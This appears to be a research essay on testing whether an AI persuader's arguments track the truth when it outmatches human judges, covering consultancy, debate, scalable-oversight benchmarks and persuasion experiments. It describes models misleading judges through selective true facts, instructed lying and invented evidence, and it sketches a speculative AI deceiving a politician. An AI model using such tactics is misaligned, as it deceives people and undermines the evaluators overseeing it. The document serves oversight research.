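# Verifying truth-tracking persuasion when the AI persuader outmatches its human evaluators

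## Truth-tracking persuasion and the problem of checking it

An AI model's persuasion tracks the truth when people come to believe its claims because they are true, and would not have believed them if they were false. On many questions, a developer can check this by looking up the right answer and comparing it with what people were persuaded to believe. This is hard to check when nobody can look up the answer and the model argues better than the people judging its arguments.

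Suppose a city council plans to make its buses free so that fewer people drive, and an AI model generates an argument that the plan will fail. According to the argument, most of the new passengers will be people who now walk or cycle, the fuller buses will run slower, and drivers will keep driving. Three intelligent readers, a lawyer, an engineer and a schoolteacher, read the argument separately, and all three are convinced. They can check parts of it, such as the passenger figures from another city. But no record shows whether the plan would work in this city, and if the council drops the plan because of the argument, there will never be a result to check the argument against.

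How much weight the council should give the three verdicts depends on something it did not observe, which is how the readers would have responded if the plan would in fact work and the model had argued just as fluently that it would fail. Their conviction is evidence only if they would then have had doubts. As an invented example, suppose the council starts at even odds, and readers of this sort accept 80 in 100 of the model's true claims and 20 in 100 of its false ones. A reader's acceptance then raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 80%. If they accepted 75 in 100 of the false claims instead, acceptance would raise it only to about 52%.

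The *persuader* is the model whose arguments are under test. The *judge* is the person who decides whether to accept its claim, or a weaker model standing in for that person. An *answer key* is a reliable record of the right answers, which the tester holds and the judge cannot see; the bus question has none. The *capability gap* is how far the persuader exceeds the judge in knowledge, reasoning or skill at arguing. When the gap is small, the judge has some chance of noticing a bad argument, so the judge's acceptance is some evidence for the claim. As the gap widens, that chance shrinks, and the judge may not notice the change because missing a flaw feels much like reading an argument that has none.

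A persuader can fail in two ways. It may convince judges of false claims, which is the danger people usually have in mind, or it may fail to convince them of true ones. A judge who rejects every claim is never deceived but also learns nothing, so a tester has to count both errors. The *acceptance gap*, the share of true claims that judges accept minus the share of false claims they accept, combines both in one number. Whether persuasion tracks the truth also depends on the judge as well as the persuader. The same model could track the truth in front of transport economists but not in front of the lawyer and the schoolteacher.

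### What two developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith come close to this standard without using the name. They accept that people will depend on AI for information they cannot easily verify, much as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, on the condition that the source is reliable and that people's trust is sensitive to that reliability, or "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". Applied to a single argument instead of a source, this condition describes truth-tracking persuasion from the reader's side.

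Askell and Carlsmith treat it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or in a way it expects would upset the person if they learned of it. This rule catches hidden pressure, but not the bus argument if the model made it openly, believed it, and was wrong. The model also has to apply the rule to itself, so the rule is of little use to an outside tester. Askell and Carlsmith concede that the line between manipulation and respectful influence is hard to draw, and they expect it to matter more as AIs gain larger epistemic advantages over people.

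OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The company reorganized it around five values on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of these values bear on persuasion. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should be honest and transparent about its knowledge, actions and doubts, and it should support human agency by leaving people better able to understand things and make their own choices. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one just because it guesses that they want to hear it. A persuader instructed to argue one side can therefore comply with the Spec, so its readers need some protection other than the default of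 objectivity.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text that goes further. OpenAI holds that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases where people most need its abilities. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately, and then support that reflection without deciding for them. This helps describe what may have gone wrong with the three readers. If the engineer would change her mind on seeing a figure that the model left out, the model has won little more than her immediate approval.

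The previous year's Spec had a different rule for political persuasion. It barred content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups, but allowed persuasive political writing for a broad audience (OpenAI, 2025). Because the rule depended on whom the writer targeted, a misleading case against free buses addressed to the whole city would not have broken it.

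Neither document provides a test of whether readers' beliefs follow the truth on questions they cannot check. OpenAI does evaluate its models against the Spec and, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, released its evaluation prompts with an earlier version. Such prompts let someone compare a model's reply with a principle. They don't show whether a reader would have believed the opposite just as readily, because that depends on the reader as well as the reply. Both companies also acknowledge that their models may not behave as described, so their stated aims cannot replace measurements of what the models do.

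### Why true statements are not enough

A simpler standard would require only that the persuader state nothing false. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, develops a standard of this kind. It proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when a system could feasibly have recognized this. The paper distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, which requires a system's assertions to match its beliefs, even if those beliefs are mistaken. Because truthfulness depends on the facts, an outsider can check a system's statements against the world without knowing what, if anything, the system believes.

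Truthfulness in this sense is worth having, but a persuader could satisfy it completely and still mislead all three readers. Suppose five comparable cities made their buses free, and traffic fell in two of them but not in the other three. The model describes only the three where traffic did not fall. Its figures and quotations are all accurate, so the lawyer spends an evening checking them, finds no errors, and ends up more confident than before. She still doesn't know about the other two cities, because checking the model's sentences one at a time does not reveal what it left out.

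Evans and colleagues saw that a truthful system could still mislead, and they suggested that users ask the system whether what it just stated was misleading. A truthful system would have to answer correctly. This is a good idea where someone can hold the system to its answer. On the bus question, though, the reader has no known correct answer to check the reply against, and has to trust it on the same grounds as the system's other statements.

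A model could also pass a test of truthfulness but fail as a truth-tracking persuader. It could state only truths, but in prose so dense or so hedged that nobody believes them. Its true claims would then be no more persuasive than false ones.

### How large the gap already is

The problem is already pressing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models persuade better than human experts in written conversation. The team ran four preregistered experiments (it filed the plans publicly before collecting data), covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or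 a human. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured every effect against that group.

The researchers took care to give the human persuaders a good chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy stances they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of roughly 10,000 conversations over their careers. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament.

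| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by one point, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The gap closed when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and message length. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, its lead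 over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That is a correlation between group averages, and the constraint changed speed and length together, so the experiments do not isolate the cause. They do suggest that a tester can narrow the gap by capping the length and speed of the persuader's messages, though the tested model would then be slower than the one people will use. Even the capped model argued as well as a coached championship debater, who would badly outmatch the lawyer, the engineer and the schoolteacher.

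Knowing the subject also didn't help people much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge of the issue, and still 5.4 points among those at the 75th. Time made more difference. An initial AI effect of 12.9 points had decayed to 1.9 when the team surveyed participants again five to ten months later. This is somewhat reassuring about public opinion, but less so about a council that votes on the evening it reads the argument.

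These experiments don't measure truth-tracking. The policy stances had no answer key, and every persuader argued for the listed stance, so the results show how far an AI can move people but not whether it could have moved them as far the other way. The experiments also involved paid online participants talking to strangers, and they compared the AI with other persuaders rather than comparing its knowledge or reasoning with a judge's. But they do cover skill at arguing, and for that part of the capability gap, it is hard to claim that the gap is still in the future.

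### The judgment under influence

People usually check a model's answer to an open question by reading it and judging whether it is good. Developers have human raters compare answers, and they train models toward the answers the raters prefer. Customers read a report and either act on it or send it back. Both checks rely on human judgment, which is what a persuader influences. A better argument for a true claim and a better-disguised argument for a false one both raise the judge's approval, so training on that approval can reward both. When the gains come from exploiting the judge's errors, the result is *judge hacking*.

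The check might still work if judges could sense when something was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing an automated fact-checker's results on the persuaders' messages with participants' reports about the persuaders. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate and accurate claims were equally associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. These participants were in a short conversation. A careful reader with more time and a search engine would presumably do better at checking individual facts, but couldn't look up the verdict on the buses.

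Adding people does not by itself solve this problem. Experts who know more than the model can check the non-experts' conclusions, as in *sandwiching* studies, but only while such experts exist and can settle the question. A second model used to assess the first is another judge whose reliability also has to be checked. If the three readers compare notes before the vote, they will find that they agree, but their agreement is not independent confirmation because their reasons all came from the same few pages.

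## Defining the property so that a model can fail the test

Even if the three readers are right about the buses, their belief could be true only by luck. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988, extracted from a 1981 book), Nozick proposed two conditions that separate knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true. If the claim were false, the person would not believe it, and if it were true, the person would. Nozick says a belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth". Philosophers call the first condition *sensitivity*.

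In one of Nozick's cases, a man floats in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. The belief is true, and the tank is part of its cause. He meets the first condition, since outside the tank nobody would be making him believe it. But he fails the second, because the psychologists could have left him in the tank and made him believe he was somewhere else. A judge facing a persuader that can argue anyone into anything is in much the same position, even when the persuader happens to argue for the truth.

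Nozick required a belief to respond only to the situation that would obtain if the claim were false, not to every imaginable falsehood. Someone who looks at a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché barns does not know that it is a barn, because he would have taken a fake for a real one, but fakes in another country would make no difference. A tester should therefore use false claims that a persuader would plausibly argue for if the truth were otherwise. If judges reject the claim that free buses will double the city's rainfall, that does not show how they would handle a plausible error about traffic.

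According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. It implies, for instance, that George knows he has hands but does not know that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon, since such a victim would also believe he had hands. This is a serious objection to a theory of knowledge, but it does not matter for a tester, who only needs a property of persuasion that is worth having and can be measured.

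### From a condition to two rates

To measure the property, a tester has to replace what a judge "would" believe with how often judges believe it. Roush's *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* turns Nozick's conditions into two probabilities. The probability that a person believes a claim should be high given that the claim is true and low given that it is false. For a persuader and its judges, these probabilities are the rates at which the judges accept true and false claims, and the acceptance gap is the difference between them.

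Arló-Costa (2006), in *Tracking Truth*, a review of Roush's book on the subject, objected that conditional probabilities have a different logic from Nozick's conditionals, and called the substitution "a change of theme". The difference matters in practice because a rate describes how judges respond to false claims of some kind. It cannot settle whether the lawyer would have rejected this claim about these buses had it been false. A tester can partly address this by giving some judges the case for the right answer to a question and others the case for a wrong answer, so that the question stays fixed while the truth of the claim varies.

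Dividing the acceptance rate for true claims by the rate for false ones, instead of subtracting, gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a judge's acceptance supports a claim. The odds that a claim is true after a judge accepts it equal the odds before anyone judged it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose judges accept 95% of a model's true claims and 80% of its false ones. The acceptance gap is 15 points and the likelihood ratio is about 1.19. If the model is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 claims the judges accept 855 true ones and 80 false ones, so 91.4% of the accepted claims are true. If the model is right 60% of the time, they accept 570 true claims and 320 false ones, so 64.0% are true. The judges' screening raises the share of true claims by only 1.4 points in the first case and 4.0 in the second, so almost all of the reliability comes from the model.

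A second invented group of judges shows why a tester should report both rates along with the gap. These judges are very hard to convince, accepting 20% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The gap is the same 15 points, but the likelihood ratio is 4.

| Judges accept | Model is right | Accepted claims that are true | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of true claims, 80% of false | 90% | 91.4% | 87.5% |
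| 95% of true claims, 80% of false | 60% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| 20% of true claims, 5% of false | 90% | 97.3% | 27.5% |
| 20% of true claims, 5% of false | 60% | 85.7% | 50.0% |

The last column gives judge accuracy, which many studies report but which is a poor guide here. The credulous judges score 87.5% with the better model, less than the 90% they would have scored by accepting everything. The suspicious judges score very poorly, although their acceptance is far more informative.

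Roush makes a related point with the example of a factory where one widget in a thousand is defective. An inspector named Smith approves every widget without looking and is right 99.9% of the time. Jones uses a detector that errs three times in a thousand, so she makes more mistakes than Smith. But out of a million widgets, she can expect to let through only 3 of the 1,000 defective ones, while Smith lets through all of them. If half the widgets in a batch are defective, half of Smith's verdicts are wrong, while Jones's error rate hardly changes. Judges who habitually accept a good model's claims are in Smith's position. Their record looks excellent as long as the model stays good, but they would be slow to notice if it changed.

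*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, describes a politician whose AI gives her months of surprising advice that turns out to be correct, then falsely reports that a longtime adviser is working against her. She has no particular reason to doubt this report more than the earlier advice. The scenario is speculative, but the arithmetic behind it is the same as Smith's.

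A model can fail only if the tester sets a pass mark before collecting the data. Roush's book put the threshold for knowledge at 95% on each side, according to Arló-Costa. The credulous judges fall far short of it, rejecting only 20% of false claims, and few judges would reach it on hard questions. A more practical pass mark is based on the decision someone has to make. If a model is right 60% of the time and the council wants 90% confidence before it acts, acceptance needs a likelihood ratio of 6, so judges who accept 95% of true claims can accept at most about 16% of false ones. The test also needs enough claims to show whether judges meet the mark. With 100 true and 100 false claims, all judged independently, a measured gap of 15 points has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

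### Assigned sides and chosen sides

The false claims in a test can arise in two ways. The tester can assign the model a side, as in *consultancy*, where one AI argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The tester can also let the model choose which answer to argue for, which is called *open consultancy*. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) ran both kinds. Their results are easy to confuse, but assigning sides shows what the model can make people believe, while letting it choose shows what it argues for when nobody has told it which side to take.

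Whether a model complies with standards like those in Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec depends mainly on what it does when it chooses which side to argue. A model that argues for a falsehood because a tester ordered it to has shown that it follows orders, and it may never do so unprompted. A model that always chooses the truth may comply perfectly even if its judges would have believed anything. A developer therefore needs the chosen-side result to know how the model behaves, and the assigned-side result to know how much protection the judges offer if that behavior changes.

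Letting the model choose which side to argue is also a bad way to estimate how often judges accept false claims, because good models make so few. A model that is right on 90% of 200 questions supplies only 20 false claims. If the judges accept 16 of them, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Those 20 claims are also honest mistakes, presumably on the harder questions, and may persuade judges differently than deliberate lies would.

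Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, designed a measure around this difficulty to compare ways people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. Their counterexample is OpenTrust, a method in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose on a sample of grade-school math problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A weak judge who always believed it would be very accurate without providing any oversight.

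Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, measures how much better the model does with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the case for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing the case for that answer. If the judge believes the model with probability 0.8 when it argues for the true answer and 0.6 when it argues for the false one, the score is about 0.29. This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, except that it uses degrees of belief instead of yes-or-no verdicts. With the credulous judges in the example above, the score would be about 0.17.

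If developers train a model to win the judge's belief, the agent score difference shows how much the training rewards it for picking the true answer. Results from tests that assign the model a side are therefore also evidence about which side it would learn to choose. A positive average is only partly reassuring, because a model trained question by question would still learn to argue for the false answer wherever that answer is easier to convince the judge of.

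Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also include a baseline in which the judge answers without hearing from the model. Judges who already know some of the answers will accept more true claims than false ones whatever the persuader does, so a tester should subtract what the judges would have believed anyway. In a small demonstration on 100 of the math problems, with GPT-4o mini as judge, consultancy, in which the judge talks with the model, did worse than this baseline and left the judge easier to mislead. Hearing a single argument without being able to ask questions did not beat the baseline either. Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides, did best.

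The study used one weak judge on easy problems, and the researchers acknowledge a deeper limitation. They produced the lies by instructing models to lie, so the results assume that a model told to deceive argues roughly as a deceptive model would.

### How much the truth helps

Tests could be somewhat less strict if true claims were naturally easier to argue for. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested for such an advantage, with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. Participants then exchanged messages with an AI model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check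 of the theories in the first three experiments classed 91% as false and 2% as true, so arguing for the theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. In the second experiment, the standard GPT-4o produced shifts of 11.9 and 12.9 points. The difference in size between the two shifts was not distinguishable from zero in either experiment. Participants in the first experiment even rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it, and thought they had learned more from the arguments for it.

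Arguing for the truth did produce large changes in belief more often. With the unguarded model, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The averages don't show this difference, but a tester who cares about people abandoning a false belief altogether might weigh it heavily. The study deliberately used participants who were undecided, so the results may not apply to people with firm views.

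Conspiracy theories are also an unusual subject, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on questions with definite answers. The study used 30 two-option questions that people find difficult, mostly on physics, probability, facts and logic. A trial group of 90 students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. In the main experiments, participants answered the questions and then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with a model assigned to argue for one option. Arguing for the correct option was more persuasive than arguing for the wrong one only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. This suggests that much of the acceptance gap has to come from the judge, who has little to contribute when the capability gap is wide.

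Jones and colleagues also varied the model's track record over the first four conversations. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. People could evidently learn whether to trust a model when someone showed them the right answers, but nobody can do that for a question like the one about the city's buses.

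### Misleading with true statements

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model was about as persuasive as before when arguing against conspiracy theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points. But it raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for them, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. The share of clearly false statements among its claims supporting the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

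This is one of the more encouraging results in the field, and it required only one paragraph of instructions. Part of the result came from conversations in which GPT-4o failed to promote the theory as assigned. This happened in 14.8% of the conversations where that was its task, and the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it had been without those instructions. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately and treat its results as exploratory. A persuader that intended to deceive people would also have no reason to follow such instructions.

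The model produced the remaining effect mostly with true statements, much as the bus argument misled the lawyer by leaving out two of the five cities. Costello and colleagues call this paltering and distinguish the "local" truth of each statement from the "global" truth of the conclusion.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 established facts bear on the bus plan. If the plan would work, 28 of them point toward success and 12 toward failure, and if it would fail, the numbers are reversed. GPT-4o made about 12 concrete, checkable claims per conversation in this experiment, so a model arguing that the plan will fail can fill a conversation with true facts whether or not it would. If the lawyer checks all 12 and finds them accurate, that result has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. She would learn much more from an estimate of how many facts the model left out and which way they point.

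In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues compared four models that were among the most capable at the time, giving each explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all moved people's beliefs substantially, both toward and away from conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in those theories fell by 14.0 points on average. A tester who measured only shifts in belief would find a very large truth advantage for GPT-5.2. That advantage came from the model's refusal to argue for falsehoods, so it is little evidence of whether people would have recognized the falsehoods if the model had argued for them.

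### Training for persuasion

A measured gap is also specific to the model version and instructions tested. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied both across three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. They measured how far each conversation moved people toward an assigned position, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training after the initial training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate.

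One of the training methods used a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. On two open models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline shift of 7.3 and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received it, 62% of the model's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate.

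The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

Like the experiments with the debaters, these do not measure an acceptance gap, but they do give a reason to expect it to shrink as developers train for persuasion. Judges who already accept 95% of true claims can accept only a few more, so if further training makes every argument more convincing, most of the increase in acceptance has to come from false claims. For instance, if acceptance rose from 95% to 98% for true claims and from 80% to 92% for false ones, the gap would fall from 15 points to 6 even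 though every measure of persuasiveness went up. A tester should therefore repeat the test after each round of training, using the instructions the model will have when deployed.

### Belief, verdict or behavior

So far, "accept" has covered several different things. A tester can ask how strongly people believe a claim before and after the conversation, ask for a verdict, or watch what they do, and the choice can decide the result. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues also had people write a social media post about their theory and rate how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against the theory cut the proportion of people who would post in its favor by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for it had much smaller effects, even with the three models that had raised belief most. The experiment therefore found a large truth advantage in what people would share but no consistent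 one in what they believed, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public.

For the council, the verdict seems the best of the three measures because it is closest to the decision and yields the two rates directly. To use a change in belief instead, the tester has to set in advance the bar that counts as acceptance. Participants in the first experiment started at an average of 55 and shifted 13.6 points to about 69, which counts as acceptance if the bar is 50 and as rejection if it is 75. Behavior matters most, but it also depends on costs and reputations unrelated to whether the argument was sound. It makes sense to collect a verdict with a confidence rating, and to add behavior where the stakes justify it.

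Different measures of persuasion can rank the same models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) compared nine published automated methods on the same fifteen models. The methods score different outcomes, such as a simulated person's intention to eat less meat, a model's answer to a factual question after it has read a misleading paragraph, and the dollars that a simulated victim gives a con artist. Seven models came first on at least one method. Across the eight methods that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Among the five most capable models, it was 0.00.

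Grouping the methods by whether they score belief, argument quality or behavior did not explain the disagreement. The kind of task seemed to matter more. Methods that asked for ordinary argument agreed moderately with each other, while those that asked for manipulation did not agree with any other method. This is suggestive at best, since there were only eight methods to compare, and a language model simulated the people being persuaded.

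The clearest lesson is to report refusals, including indirect ones, separately from persuasive success, as Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend. One of the methods asks a model to write paragraphs supporting false answers. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false answer in 64% of them, which gave it a low score for persuasion, but when it did support the false answer, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Separating refusals matters even more for truth-tracking, which requires comparing a model's success on true claims with its success on false ones. None of the nine methods makes this comparison, and a tester who adapts them to do so will find that almost all refusals occur on false claims. Counting those refusals as failures to persuade would widen the gap between acceptance of true and false claims even if the judges had not caught any bad arguments.

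## Choosing questions whose answers are known but which judges cannot check

To count how often judges accept true and false claims, a tester has to know which claims are true. Nobody knows this about the bus plan, so the tester uses *known-answer questions*, which have an answer key, in place of questions that have none. The tester must have the answer, the judge must be unable to reach it without the persuader, and the persuader must be unable to tell the question from one a real user would ask. These requirements conflict, because the judge can often look up an answer that is easy to establish, and a question that experts have carefully written and checked tends to look like an exam question.

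### Judges who lack information and judges who lack skill

The easiest way to stop a judge from checking an answer is to withhold the source material. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. The persuaders had the whole story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, and the persuaders' arguments and quotations, with a tool marking the quotations that matched the text. The study used only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous, so the answer key is very reliable.

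Without the story, human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time and model judges 48%, where guessing would get 50%. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so the model judges without it had the ability to answer and lacked only the text. This is an *information gap*. A judge has a *skill gap* when it has all the relevant information and still cannot work out whether a claim is true.

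A persuader can close an information gap by quoting the evidence. Suppose a tester hides a traffic report from the lawyer, and the model quotes the line that gives the result. She answers correctly, but she only had to read that line. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage of debate on hidden-passage questions weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from retrieving evidence. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman says that if a debate about a story runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting all of it, and the judge can read the story and ignore the arguments.

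To find out which gap a question creates, a tester can give some judges the source material and no persuader. If they answer well, the gap was one of information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used two versions of a set of difficult science questions, one with an explanatory article that only the persuaders could see and one with no article, so that the two gaps could be compared on similar material. The bus question involves both gaps, because the lawyer has not seen the passenger counts and could not assess a traffic model if someone gave her one. Hiding passages from judges imitates only her lack of information.

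### Questions that take expertise

GPQA is the best-known attempt to create a skill gap. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions so that a search engine would not help. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access got 34% right after an average of more than 30 minutes, compared with 25% for guessing. People who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65%. The hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, contains the 198 questions that both independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

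Judges facing GPQA Diamond questions are in much the same position as a careful reader who still cannot tell which answer is right after an evening with a search engine. But models now answer most of these questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* no longer tests new models on the set. A high score partly helps, because testers can instruct a persuader that can identify the right answer to argue for one it has identified as wrong. If the persuader chooses which answer to defend, however, it will make false claims on only about seven of the 198 questions. A judge working at home can also now paste a question into a chatbot that gets 19 in 20 of them right, so testers have to control what judges can open on their screens.

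Programs can check answers in code and logic. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which an answer counts only if it matches a hidden grid exactly. They chose these after finding that most available benchmarks were too easy for current models or unreliably labeled. The judge, a weaker model, saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The researchers could also measure the capability gap by having the persuader and the judge attempt each task alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the persuaders, solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

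Here the accuracy of the answer key depends on the program that checks the answers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass, and others require details missing from the task description. In a persuasion test, a judge who correctly rejected an incomplete fix that had passed would be marked as rejecting a true claim. Code also reproduces only part of the council's problem, since anyone who doubts a program can run it.

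A tester who wants to know why judges reject a false claim can plant the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) pairs correct step-by-step solutions to 191 GPQA Diamond questions with deceptive ones. GPT-4 drafted the deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them, aiming for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. The dataset records the step at which each deceptive solution first goes wrong, so the tester can ask judges to point to the error and distinguish those who found it from those who distrust everything.

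Testers can plant only the errors they think of, and a persuader trained to win may find more effective ones. Planted errors also tend to sit in a single step, whereas the argument that misled the lawyer had no wrong step but left out two cities. A tester could plant that kind of fault too, by deleting two cities from a fair summary of five.

The arguments for the true side also need checking. In a programming dataset that Recchia and colleagues also built, experts found problems in 323 of 648 GPT-4 arguments for the correct verdict. A judge who reads carefully may notice such a problem, reject the claim because of it, and so get the question wrong.

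### Answers that are not public yet

Forecasts come closest to the bus question. Suppose another city will make its buses free next month and publish traffic counts six months later. A persuader argues that car traffic will fall by at least 5%, or that it won't, and judges give their verdicts now. This is the sort of question a council would ask, and nobody can leak the answer or train a model on it because the answer does not exist yet.

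Forecasts cannot show what happens when a model knowingly argues for something false, because the persuader does not know the answer either. Luck also affects the score. A judge who accepts forecasts that the evidence supports at 70% will be wrong three times in ten, even if the arguments are good and the judge reads them well. Using many forecasts averages out the luck, but they take time to resolve, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The traffic counts would also show only what happened in the other city, not whether the free buses caused it.

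Unpublished research gives the tester an answer immediately. A transport institute that has finished but not released a before-and-after study could share the result on condition that the test stays private. The answer is then missing from the web and the training data, although the persuader may again be guessing. Such results are scarce, and their owners have good reasons to keep them private. A single study's conclusions can also be wrong, so it is safer to ask what the researchers measured, such as whether traffic on the main roads fell, than what the results meant.

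### Machine-checked proofs

Experts can write a trustworthy answer key only for questions they can settle, which limits how far the persuader can outmatch everyone. Proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoid this limit because Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A tester can rely on such a proof even if no one on the team can follow it.

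AI models have recently supplied very hard examples of such questions. In November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, shapes that generalize polygons and cubes to any number of dimensions. The conjecture held that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners of a polytope never exceeds a fixed polynomial in its dimension and number of flat sides. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it.

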